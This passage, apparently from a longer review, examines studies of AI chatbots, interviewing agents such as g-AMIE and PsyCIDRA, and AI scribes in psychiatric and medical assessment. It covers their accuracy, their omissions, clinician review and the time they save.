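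The committee also considered the tools low-risk, partly because a clinician still assesses each patient and other ways to refer remain. Its experts said that less experienced staff often collect too little information before assessments, which leads to wrong diagnoses. A chatbot that asks every standard question could reduce this problem. To test this, the experts suggested comparing diagnoses from assessments that follow a chatbot referral with those from an internationally recognized "gold standard" assessment. Making the same comparison for patients who came by other routes would show whether the chatbot made a difference.

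### What the clinician doesn't see

Some of the experts worried that the software might present information selectively and so make a wrong diagnosis more likely. Clinicians could find such an error hard to catch because they review only the information that the software collects and displays.

Suppose the man who worries all day has OCD. He has intrusive thoughts about harming his family and spends hours checking that he hasn't, but he is ashamed and types only "constant worry, can't sleep". His depression and anxiety scores are high. The machine-learning model ranks generalized anxiety disorder and depression first, so the chatbot doesn't give him the OCD questionnaire. Everything in the clinician's report is accurate, but it all makes OCD seem less likely.

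A missing questionnaire is harder to notice than a wrong answer. Unless the clinician sees a list of the disorders the chatbot did not ask about, they may assume that it covered everything important. Such a list would serve the same purpose as the "not assessable" rating in the AMDP system.

The software can also affect how much time the clinician has to discover the omission. If a service uses the questionnaire scores to set the length of the appointment, a patient who understates his symptoms may get a short one, with less time for the unplanned questions that might reveal the problem.

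The screening questions that clinicians ask during the assessment should catch many such cases, if clinicians still ask them in full. Limbic told NICE that its tool lets clinicians move on from opening questions such as "what's brought you here today?" to testing hypotheses about the diagnosis. But that opening question may be the best chance for a patient to say aloud a worry he couldn't bring himself to type into a chatbot.

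## A model that interviews the patient and a clinician who approves the diagnosis

In NHS Talking Therapies, a clinician still assesses every patient after the chatbot has asked its questions. In a sign-off workflow, a model can conduct the whole interview, and the clinician may approve its diagnosis without speaking to the patient. This could save much more time than a questionnaire. The most detailed test of this arrangement was in general medicine. In psychiatry, researchers have so far tested interviews by models, but not the step where a clinician approves the diagnosis.

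### How guardrailed AMIE works

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) introduced a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, that must not give patients a diagnosis or individual medical advice. It divides the work among three agents, which all run on Gemini 2.0 Flash but have different instructions.

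The first agent takes the history. It begins with broad questions and updates a summary of the patient before each new question. Once it has a preliminary list of diagnoses, it asks questions to help tell them apart. Finally, it gives the patient a summary to correct, invites questions and explains that a physician will see the transcript. In one test scenario, a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain had vomited twice. She did not mention that the vomit seemed to contain coffee grounds, a possible sign of bleeding, until the agent had summarized her case and asked whether it had missed anything.

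The second agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis, or recommends a test or treatment for this patient, the agent rewrites it, making up to three attempts. It is not always clear what counts as advice. When three medical students labeled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations as advice or not, they agreed 80% of the time. In 96% of turns, Gemini matched the combined labels of the two students who agreed with each other most.

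After the conversation, the third agent writes a medical note. It records the patient's account and any measurements, uses them to propose a ranked list of diagnoses and a plan, and then drafts a message to the patient.

A physician reviews the case later in an interface called the clinician cockpit, which shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, then send the message or request a follow-up consultation. Ten outpatient physicians helped design the cockpit, and all of them wanted access to the full transcript.

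### A trial with patient actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios. In each, an actor played the patient in three text chats, one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career primary care physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 physicians, ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants had to follow g-AMIE's rule against giving advice, and wrote the same kind of note and draft message. Twenty physicians with more experience then acted as overseers, without knowing who had conducted each interview. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

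| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Overseer sent the message, edited or not | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall quality after review rated favorably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

The second row comes from an automated grader that also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the physicians who rated the diagnoses preferred g-AMIE's too.

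These figures do not show that g-AMIE diagnoses better than physicians do. In *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025), who worked on the system, point out that nobody had trained the human groups for this workflow, and that the trial probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly. Physicians learn to link their questions to possible diagnoses and are used to telling patients what they think, but in the trial they had to type and keep their opinions from patients. The trial also had no group of physicians who saw patients as they usually do, so it can't show whether a clinic would do better with g-AMIE than without it.

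Even when the overseers started from g-AMIE's drafts, raters considered their final decisions appropriate in only 50% of cases, compared with 40% and 28% for the two human groups. In another 43% of g-AMIE cases, the raters thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 7% they blamed a lack of information.

### What the overseers changed and missed

The physicians rated each note before and after editing, so the trial compares the model alone with the hybrid on the same cases. The published percentages imply that the overseers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases, made it worse in 13 and left it unchanged in 43, which shows no sign of complementarity. Edits helped the human interviewers' drafts more often, improving the diagnoses in 12 of the physicians' cases and ten of those from the nurse practitioners and physician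 assistants.

Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this contrast could partly be regression toward the mean, since a very good draft has more room to get worse. Some of the 13 declines may also reflect raters' preferences. Overseers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes by cutting the reasons for its diagnoses, and a rater who wanted those reasons could have scored the shorter version lower.

Overseers were good at catching invented or misremembered details. These appeared about as often in g-AMIE's notes (12.5%) as in the human groups' notes (21% and 14.3%). One g-AMIE note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. An overseer can find that kind of error by comparing the note with the transcript.

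Omissions from both are harder to notice. Overseers often added a referral to more urgent care, but the raters still found plans that lacked one. For the woman with stomach pain, the overseer added safety advice to g-AMIE's message but did not name a drug and dose to reduce stomach acid or specify a test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes many ulcers. The reviewed plans from the human interviewers for the same patient included the drug, dose and test.

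### Time and mental effort

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. This comparison is between two separate studies rather than randomized groups. Typing a consultation is also slow, so the time saved compared with a spoken consultation is unknown.

The 40% also leaves out the follow-up consultations that overseers requested in 7% of cases. If a full text consultation takes one unit of time, a review takes 0.6. If a share *f* of patients then needs a full consultation as well, the average physician time per patient is

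0.6 + *f*

If 7% of patients need a follow-up (*f* = 0.07), the saving falls from 40% to 33%. It disappears if 40% need one, which is conceivable in psychiatry because a clinician may want to see and hear the patient before deciding.

Seven overseers described the work in interviews and rated its mental demands. They found editing tiring, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once. They wanted shorter notes with bullet points. They could only send a message or request a follow-up, and also wanted options such as calling the patient, ordering a test or arranging emergency care. Overseers still rated the experience as fair or better in 80% of g-AMIE cases, compared with 65% and 75% for the human groups. But they had no patients waiting during the trial. Clinicians sometimes accept wrong output even when they have time to check it, and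 a queue of long notes could make this more likely.

### A hundred patients in a Boston clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, published in March 2026. They recruited adults with urgent-care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred patients completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

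This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, as topics to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received the transcript and a summary, then saw the patient as usual. The study therefore tested a workflow closer to intake than to one where a clinician approves the model's diagnosis.

A second physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. This supervisor had to stop the chat if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, if AMIE caused serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No supervisor stopped a chat under these rules. Supervisors stepped in with a comment three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

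No stops in 100 conversations is encouraging but does not mean the risk is close to zero. If the true rate of stops is *r*, the chance of seeing none in 100 conversations is

(1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰

This is 5% when *r* is about 3%, so the result is compatible with a rate of up to about three stops per 100 conversations. The patients were also at low risk. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help for a mental health problem.

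To check the diagnoses, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's records eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included this diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. It was in the top three for 73 patients and first for 55 (56%). But the treating clinicians had access to AMIE's list before they made their own diagnoses, and in 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis. Some of the agreement could therefore reflect AMIE's influence on the clinicians.

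Physicians who did not know which diagnoses and plans were AMIE's found no significant difference in quality between its diagnoses and the clinicians'. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. These ratings compare AMIE alone with clinicians who could read its interview, examine the patient and consult the medical record. The study had no control group that skipped the chat, so Brodeur and colleagues can't show whether AMIE made the visits more accurate, safer or shorter.

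Clinicians who had read the transcript or summary found it helpful in 75% of 44 survey responses. In another 16 responses, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read it. Live supervision is a sensible precaution in a first study, but it wouldn't save a service any physician time, because a physician has to sit through every conversation.

Screening out mental health problems was difficult. One patient had booked the appointment for a different reason, and the researchers learned only during the chat that the patient really wanted to discuss a mental health concern. They excluded the patient because nobody had validated AMIE for psychiatry.

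### An agent trained for psychiatric intake

Studies of medical interviewing systems have mostly left out psychiatry, although psychiatric diagnosis depends on the interview more than most other diagnoses do. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (October 2026), Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues reported an attempt to train a model to conduct psychiatric interviews. They started with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, and had it interview simulated patients drawn from more than 48,000 invented cases.

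A second model played the patient and tracked the patient's mood and honesty at each turn. It revealed important facts, such as a failed treatment or thoughts of suicide, only if the interviewer had built some trust and asked the right questions. A third model scored each interview on diagnosis, communication and safety, and reinforcement learning adjusted the interviewer to raise those scores.

The researchers then compared the trained agent with the same model before training, giving both the same instructions. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients in 60 scenarios, and each version conducted one interview per scenario. Another 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts. Neither group knew which version had conducted each interview. The trained agent received the higher grade in 46 of the 60 scenarios. Further tests used simulated patients, including 256 designed to provoke unsafe behavior.

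| Result | Patients | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate list of diagnoses | Psychiatrists | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | Psychiatrists | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Missed at least one critical question | Simulated | 96.9% | 60.6% |
| Failed to send a patient in crisis to urgent care | Simulated, designed to provoke errors | 30.5% | 12.9% |

The improvement is large, but the model started from a low level. On an 18-item rating of clinical skills, the trained agent averaged 3.04 out of 5, just above "satisfactory". No psychiatrist, psychologist or social worker interviewed the same patients, so the study can't show how the agent compares with a human clinician. Psychiatrists playing patients may also present symptoms that match the textbook more closely than real patients' symptoms do.

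No clinician used the agent's output to make a decision, either. Schmidgall and colleagues argue that checking the output can't fix most of the remaining errors. A filter can block a dangerous prescription because the drug's name is in the text, but it has nothing to block if the agent never asked the question that would have revealed a crisis. A clinician who signs off from the transcript has the same problem. The researchers therefore propose a checklist that keeps the interview open until the agent has covered the required safety questions, and a clinician's check at handover.

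If 20 of 1,000 patients concealed a crisis and the agent failed to send 12.9% of them to urgent care, it would miss two or three patients. The reviewing psychiatrist would have to find them among 1,000 transcripts, and their transcripts might look unremarkable. The 12.9% comes from cases written to mislead the agent, so the rate in a real clinic could be quite different.

The trained agent's interviews were also long, with a median of 60 turns when psychiatrists played the patients, compared with eight before training. The extra questions probably helped it find more, but a clinician who wanted to read the whole conversation would need more time to check the agent's work.

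### Two psychologists and 101 volunteers

In the second psychiatric study from October 2026, *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) built a system called PsyCIDRA at the University of Tehran. They tested it with adult volunteers in Iran, who chatted with it in Persian as themselves rather than playing a role.

PsyCIDRA has two agents, an interviewer and a diagnostic agent. The interviewer keeps private notes on what it has learned, what it has covered and what is still unclear, and can look up ICD-11 criteria to decide what to ask. The diagnostic agent then reads only the transcript and writes a report for an expert to review. It marks each piece of evidence as present, denied, unclear or not assessed, and proposes up to three diagnoses, or none if the transcript doesn't support one.

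The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to be interviewed by PsyCIDRA or by its underlying model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with simpler instructions and no tools. After exclusions, 49 interviews by PsyCIDRA and 52 by the simpler version remained. Two psychologists independently read every transcript without seeing the model's report or knowing which system had conducted the interview. They decided whether each transcript supported a diagnosis and, if so, which one, then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

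PsyCIDRA agreed with the psychologists on whether to propose a diagnosis in 39 of 49 cases (79.6%), and the simpler version did so in 34 of 52 (65.4%). The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 31, so it could be due to chance.

Mohammadi and colleagues also had both diagnostic agents read all 101 transcripts. The psychologists found that 58 of these did not support any diagnosis, but PsyCIDRA's agent proposed one for 19 of the 58, and the simpler version did so for 31. Models also gave too many diagnoses on the teaching cases that Sarma and colleagues used. In a sign-off workflow, a clinician would have to reject unsupported diagnoses, which may be harder than choosing between two plausible ones.

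The psychologists rated PsyCIDRA's interviews higher than the simpler version's for rapport and flow, but slightly lower for diagnostic questioning (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5). They also had concerns about how PsyCIDRA handled a possible crisis in two of its 49 interviews.

The psychologists assessed only the transcripts, so they had no more information than the diagnostic agent about anything the interviewer had failed to ask. Their agreement with the agent shows how well it interprets a transcript, but not whether the interview covered what was needed for a diagnosis.

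Because the psychologists did not see the model's reports, the study also can't show how a report would affect their decisions or how long they would take to check it. To test clinician approval, researchers could give some psychiatrists the transcript alone and others the transcript with the report, then record their diagnoses and the time they took. Another clinician would have to conduct a new interview with each patient to provide the reference diagnosis. Researchers could also deliberately leave an important question out of some of the model's interviews to see how often psychiatrists ask for a follow-up.

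### Why a clinician has to approve the diagnosis

Google added the physician to g-AMIE for regulatory reasons as well as for accuracy. Stutz and Harris explain that diagnoses and treatment plans for individual patients are regulated activities, and that a licensed professional must review and approve them before anyone shares them with the patient. The physician remains accountable for the decision. The Boston version of AMIE went further and told patients about possible diagnoses before their appointment, but tentatively and in a supervised study to which they had consented.

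Some laws now deal with AI directly. Under the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Illinois adopted in August 2025, licensed therapists such as psychologists and clinical social workers must review and approve any therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans that AI produces. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. A psychologist in Illinois who had a model interview patients but approved every diagnosis might therefore still break the law.

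Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article does not itself require a clinician to approve each diagnosis. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk if EU medical-device rules require an outside body to assess it. The article would apply to medical devices from August 2027 under the timetable adopted in 2024, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

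Neither law sets a standard for how accurate the reviewer must be. An overseer's signature on a g-AMIE draft doesn't show whether they read it carefully or approved it after ten seconds. A service that wants review to improve diagnoses has to measure separately whether it does, for instance by having independent clinicians rate a sample of cases before and after editing, as Vedadi and colleagues did.

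### Loosening review in stages

Physicians could also review fewer cases as evidence about a system accumulates. Utah began a pilot of this kind in October 2026, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review. An AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and other topical products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

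If the first stage produced no serious errors, the calculation used for the Boston study would put the upper limit on the true error rate at about 3%. If there were none after 500 patients, the limit would fall to about 0.6%. Both limits assume that the reviewing physician recognizes every serious error.

That assumption is more reasonable for acne than for psychiatric disorders. An unsuitable topical treatment usually causes limited harm, and the patient can see whether the skin improves. If a model mistakes bipolar disorder for depression, the error may not show until the patient has a manic episode months later, and the psychiatrist who approved the diagnosis might never hear about it. A service that adopted Utah's schedule for psychiatric diagnoses would have to follow its first 100 patients for months, and interview some of them again, before it could count the errors.

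## Notes and reports drafted by a model and edited by the clinician

In a draft-and-edit workflow, the clinician has met the patient and delegates only the writing. The writing matters because most people who later make decisions about the patient will know the assessment only from the document. A psychological report contains the diagnosis, the reasons for it, the interpretation of any tests and the recommendations, and a school, court or another clinician may rely on it for years. Paperwork also takes up much of a clinician's day. Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, cite a US study in which physicians spent 49% of their office hours on electronic records and other desk work.

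### From the recording to the signature

Gülegen and colleagues, most of them at the Charité hospital in Berlin, tested a product called QUIXXS. A smartphone records the interview, and OpenAI's Whisper transcribes it. GPT-4 summarizes the transcript in segments of about five minutes, and the software combines the summaries to fill in a report template. The clinician then has to check, edit and sign the draft.

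Errors can enter at each step. In one transcript, "months" became "years", so the draft placed the end of a patient's relationship five or six years earlier instead of five or six months, which hid the link between the breakup and the start of her depression. Another patient correctly spelled "radio" backward, but the transcript contained only the first three letters, which made his concentration look impaired.

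GPT-4 also made mistakes when the transcript was right. It left out one patient's appendix operation and hay fever. It wrote that he took the antidepressant mirtazapine for sleep problems, although his psychiatrist had prescribed it for depression. It described his movements as slowed, although nobody can tell this from a transcript and the interviewer had judged them normal. It also wrote that suicidality was present, while the interviewer had recorded passive death wishes without suicidal thoughts or plans.

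Some findings that a model makes up look just like good professional writing. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician who had asked a patient about hearing voices was pleased that the software wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". If the clinician had not asked, the same phrase would have recorded an assessment that did not happen.

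A report on psychological tests is based on scores as well as a conversation. Suppose a patient scores 85 on a memory test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in six scores that low or lower, so a draft that calls the result "a memory impairment typical of ADHD" goes much too far. A psychologist who only checks the draft's numbers against the score sheet would miss this error.

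### Drafts of six psychiatric interviews

Gülegen and colleagues recorded six simulated admission interviews in German, with nurses, residents and volunteers playing the patients. The interviewers wrote their own reports as usual. Raters used a list of 209 items to compare these reports and GPT-4's unedited drafts with the recordings. The paper was submitted in May 2025 and does not include the dates of the tests.

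| Average per interview | Clinician's report | GPT-4's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 78% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Items left out | 6.3 | 33.5 |
| Items the recording did not support | 7.0 | 13.2 |

The drafts' clearest weakness was omission, because the difference in unsupported items was not statistically significant. GPT-4 recorded family history perfectly but had an F1 of only 0.50 on the patient's current mental state, against the clinicians' 0.94. A diagnosis depends most on that part of the report. A newer model might do better, since GPT-5.1 roughly matched the average clinician when Lenz and colleagues had it rate symptoms from transcripts. The clinicians also made mistakes. One wrote that a patient had remembered all three words in a memory test, when the recording showed that she had not.

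Nobody edited the drafts, so the study can't show how many errors would remain after a clinician's review. Gülegen and colleagues expect corrections to take much less time than writing a report, but they did not time either. The average draft had about 47 errors, so a clinician who needed 15 seconds to find and fix each one would spend nearly 12 minutes on corrections alone. The company that makes QUIXXS funded the study and employed one of its four authors.

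Omissions are also a problem in routine use. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, physicians and psychologists generally liked the scribe but reported missing information and thin coverage of patients' psychological and social circumstances. Clinicians who conducted the session can notice such gaps more easily than someone signing off on an interview conducted by a model, provided they check the draft while they still remember what the patient said. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026) advises psychologists to analyze a model's text critically instead of treating it as a draft that needs only light editing.

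### What an error rate of 26% to 36% means

Wang and colleagues' review of ten studies found that working with a model improved the quality of documents, but that about 26% to 36% of the documents contained factual errors. The review's abstract doesn't identify the studies behind these figures. The 36% probably comes from *ChatGPT's Ability to Assist with Clinical Documentation* (Baker, Dwyer and colleagues, 2024), which reports the same percentage, but the source of the 26% is unclear.

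In Baker and colleagues' experiment, 11 medical students, orthopedic residents and surgeons interviewed actors playing patients and each wrote up three histories, one by typing, one by dictation and one with ChatGPT. Using ChatGPT was faster than typing but slower than dictation, and four of the 11 ChatGPT documents (36%) contained erroneous information. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 69%, so the result is weak evidence of how often even that version of ChatGPT would make a mistake, and weaker evidence about current models.

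The rate also depends on what researchers count. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and Dubois (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from model-written notes, and 1.47% contained invented or unsupported content. That sounds far better than 36%, but a note has many sentences. If errors fall independently, the chance that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)ⁿ

The share of notes containing at least one error would be 26% for notes of 20 sentences and 36% for notes of 30. The actual shares would be lower because errors probably cluster in difficult notes, but the two kinds of figure are compatible.

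Reported error rates also depend heavily on whether they include omissions. Stanford University (2026) describes a pilot of a tool that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft hospital discharge summaries. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 25% of the summaries were missing information, 20% had factual mistakes and only 2% had made-up content. Some of the missing information concerned events after the model had written its overnight draft. Reporting only the rate of made-up content would greatly understate how often the drafts need correcting.

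### Whether editing repairs the draft

The best test of the complete workflow comes from ophthalmology. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians at Kyoto University Hospital to write documents from scratch or edit drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. In February and March 2025, 17 physicians each produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients. The researchers also kept the unedited drafts, so the study compares clinicians alone, the model alone and clinicians editing the model's drafts.

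| | Clinician alone | Unedited draft | Edited draft | Time difference, edited draft vs. clinician alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary (quality out of 10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 | −59 seconds (−151 to 32) |
| Referral letter (quality out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 | +53 seconds (−7 to 113) |

On average, the edited drafts scored highest for both documents. This complementarity was rare in the diagnostic studies. The advantage over clinicians working alone was statistically significant only for the referral letters. Combining a model and a clinician may work better for documents than for diagnosis because a document can use both contributions. The model gathers facts from the record and the clinician corrects them, whereas diagnosis often requires choosing between two answers.

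The two differences add up to about six seconds saved per patient, and neither was statistically significant. A referral letter took less than three minutes to write from scratch, so there was little time to save, and the physicians may have spent extra time adapting the draft to their own style. The quality scores are also uncertain because a single ophthalmologist graded each case, and the graders often guessed correctly how a document had been written. The graders co-wrote the paper, and their department had helped develop the software.

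Editing works less well when the editor is in a hurry. In *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, ten residents had limited time to improve hospital-stay summaries written by physicians or a model. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* appears to describe the same study. The residents changed a smaller share of the model's text, but senior physicians reviewing the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. NYU Langone has since linked every fact in a draft to its source in the record. These links make the draft's contents quicker to check but don't show what the model left out.

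### When checking cancels the saving

A draft saves time only if checking and repairing it takes less time than writing the note unaided:

time saved = unaided writing time − (verification time + share of drafts needing repair × repair time)

Suppose a psychologist needs 15 minutes to write a note and six to check a draft, and that 30% of drafts need ten minutes of repair. The average saving per note is

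15 − (6 + 0.3 × 10) = 6 minutes

If checking takes 12 minutes, for example because the psychologist has to replay parts of the recording, the draft saves no time. Drafts are least likely to save time on short documents, such as the Kyoto referral letters.

The same formula shows why hurried checking looks like efficiency. Suppose the psychologist spends only two minutes on each draft and notices a third of those that need repair. Repairs then fall from 30% to 10% of drafts, and the apparent saving is

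15 − (2 + 0.1 × 10) = 12 minutes

The time saved has doubled, but 20 of every 100 signed notes now contain an error that a careful check would have caught. The psychologist saves 600 minutes over those 100 notes compared with careful checking. That gain disappears if each missed error later takes up 30 minutes of someone's time, quite possibly a colleague's or the patient's. In a study that measured only the psychologist's time, the careless version would look better. Takayama and colleagues found two earlier studies that had timed clinicians editing a model's drafts. Both reported time savings, but neither assessed the quality of the edited documents.

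### Time saved in mental health services

The largest reported time saving in psychiatry comes from a clinic for children and adolescents in northwest London. *Evaluating artificial intelligence ambient voice technology as a documentation assistant in psychiatry* (Stanton, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) tested Anathem, an AI scribe that records consultations and drafts the notes and letters. Between July and October 2024, ten clinicians documented their appointments as usual for two weeks and then had access to Anathem for ten weeks. The median time for paperwork fell from 27 minutes per appointment to 10 minutes.

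The clinicians timed themselves and recorded times for only about half of the appointments in which they used Anathem. They could also go back to writing notes by hand whenever they preferred, perhaps for more complicated patients. One clinician accounted for 38% of the sessions with the software. In the published ratings, the share satisfied with the accuracy of their notes rose from 13% to 92%, but each clinician rated their manual notes only once, so the 13% may be one person out of eight.

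Stanton, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Implementation of AI Ambient Voice Technology in Child and Adolescent Mental Health*, reports a second phase with 37 clinicians at three sites. They spent 28% less time on paperwork with the ambient voice software, compared with about 55% less in the first phase, and were no more likely to feel that they worked efficiently. More were satisfied with the accuracy of manual notes (85%) than with that of AI-assisted notes (69%), although the difference was not statistically significant.

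*Multi-Site Implementation of AI Ambient Voice Technology in Mental Health*, a conference abstract evidently about the same phase, gives different satisfaction figures. It reports that 93% were satisfied with the accuracy of manual notes and 60% with that of AI-assisted notes, a difference the researchers call significant. The two accounts also give different dates for the study. They agree on the time saving and that satisfaction was lower with AI-assisted notes, but how much lower is unclear.

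Recording can also affect the assessment. In the first phase, 22 of the 25 patients and carers who filled in a questionnaire (88%) did not feel restricted in what they could express, but the other three may have held something back. When the Royal College of Psychiatrists announced that it was preparing guidance with NHS England, it acknowledged that the technology may not be clinically appropriate in some situations (RCPsych, 2026).

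The largest mental health study, *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (McCrudden, Swirbul and colleagues, 2026), analyzed more than 286,000 notes by therapists at Talkspace, an online therapy company. The therapists wrote them with the company's tool, Smart Notes, in the year after it launched in April 2024. All five authors worked for Talkspace. Therapists had to make at least one edit before the software would accept a note, and the submitted notes were on average 93% similar to the drafts. The study did not directly measure time spent on notes.

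That similarity could mean that the drafts were good or that therapists hardly checked them. The measure compares how much text two versions share, so changing "reports suicidal thoughts" to "denies suicidal thoughts" in a 200-word note would leave the similarity close to 100%. Correcting a comma would satisfy the rule about editing. Talkspace had also revised its instructions to the model until average similarity stayed above 90%, which favors drafts that therapists change little, whether or not the drafts are accurate. Therapists rated only 6.5% of the notes and gave a thumbs-up to about 98% of those.

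### Randomized trials of AI scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial by Lukac and colleagues with 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties. Between November 2024 and January 2025, one group used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another used Nabla, and a third wrote notes as usual. Nabla reduced the time physicians spent in their notes by 9.5% compared with usual care, or a little under a minute and a half for a 15-minute note. DAX made no significant difference. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, the scribes made clinically significant errors that physicians had to correct.

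Physicians nevertheless found the work less demanding with either scribe. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review, reports significant reductions in task load of 39.9 points for DAX and 31.7 for Nabla. DAX therefore made the work feel easier without clearly saving time, perhaps because checking a draft is less tiring than composing a note from memory, even if it takes as long. But the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so their ratings may partly reflect an expectation of relief.

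Another trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all groups eventually receive the tool but start at different, randomly assigned times. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day and that clinicians were less exhausted, but that their professional fulfillment did not improve significantly.

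The results for mental health clinicians remain uncertain. Lukac and colleagues' trial included only physicians, which leaves out psychologists and most therapists, and its average across 14 specialties doesn't show what happened in psychiatry. A psychiatrist's note contains more narrative than most, so a draft could save more writing but also take longer to check.

### Time, effort and burnout

Clinicians' impressions are a poor guide to time saved. In the Stanford pilot, five of seven physicians reduced their median documentation time, by up to 2.9 minutes, but the saving was not statistically significant. Two-thirds still felt that the tool saved them time. The London clinicians' self-reported times therefore call for caution. The Stanford physicians' burnout scores also fell, from above the usual cutoff for clinically significant burnout to below it, probably for reasons other than time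 saved.

Larger studies have had similar results. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers, thinks the reductions are too small to fully explain changes in burnout.

Findings on burnout are also the most vulnerable to weak study designs. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, and the tool's novelty could have affected the results over such a short period. In the review on cognitive workload, the prediction intervals for the pooled burnout studies included no effect, so another clinic might see no improvement.

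### Where the saved time goes

A service can use saved time for longer conversations, shorter working days or more patients. After Talkspace introduced Smart Notes, its full-time therapists' average caseload rose from 18.0 to 19.4 clients a week, and their sessions rose from 15.5 to 16.5. Their recorded hours, which included client contact and vacation but not paperwork, hardly changed. McCrudden and colleagues acknowledge that the company's caseloads may have been growing anyway, and their analysis of earlier years supports that possibility.

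In a multisite study described in *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, clinicians with a scribe spent 13.4 fewer minutes on electronic records per eight hours of scheduled appointments and saw 0.49 more patients a week. A clinician with 32 scheduled hours a week would save about 54 minutes. If a visit takes half an hour, the extra patients would take up about 15 of those minutes. The rest could have gone to existing patients, other work or finishing earlier.

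Extra appointments would help people on waiting lists, but they could also cancel out therapists' relief from note-writing, since each additional client brings more emotional work and another note. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust has a project to find out whether AI note-taking in its child and adolescent services leads to more appointments. The project would also have to look at what happens in those appointments to learn whether patients benefit.

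*Changes in psychiatric documentation and treatment in primary care* compared more than 20,000 annual checkups, about 5,000 of them with an AI scribe. Notes written with a scribe listed more psychiatric symptoms, but visits with a scribe were less likely to lead to an intervention for depression. Doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so the visits may have differed in other ways. The software may also have recorded symptoms that the doctor never considered.

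### Reports on psychological tests

There is little evidence on psychological and neuropsychological test reports. The studies above cover session notes, interview reports, letters and hospital summaries, none of which required a psychologist to interpret a set of test scores. The closest discussion, *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, draws on studies of general medical notes and treats even occasional fabrications as unacceptable in a report for a court.

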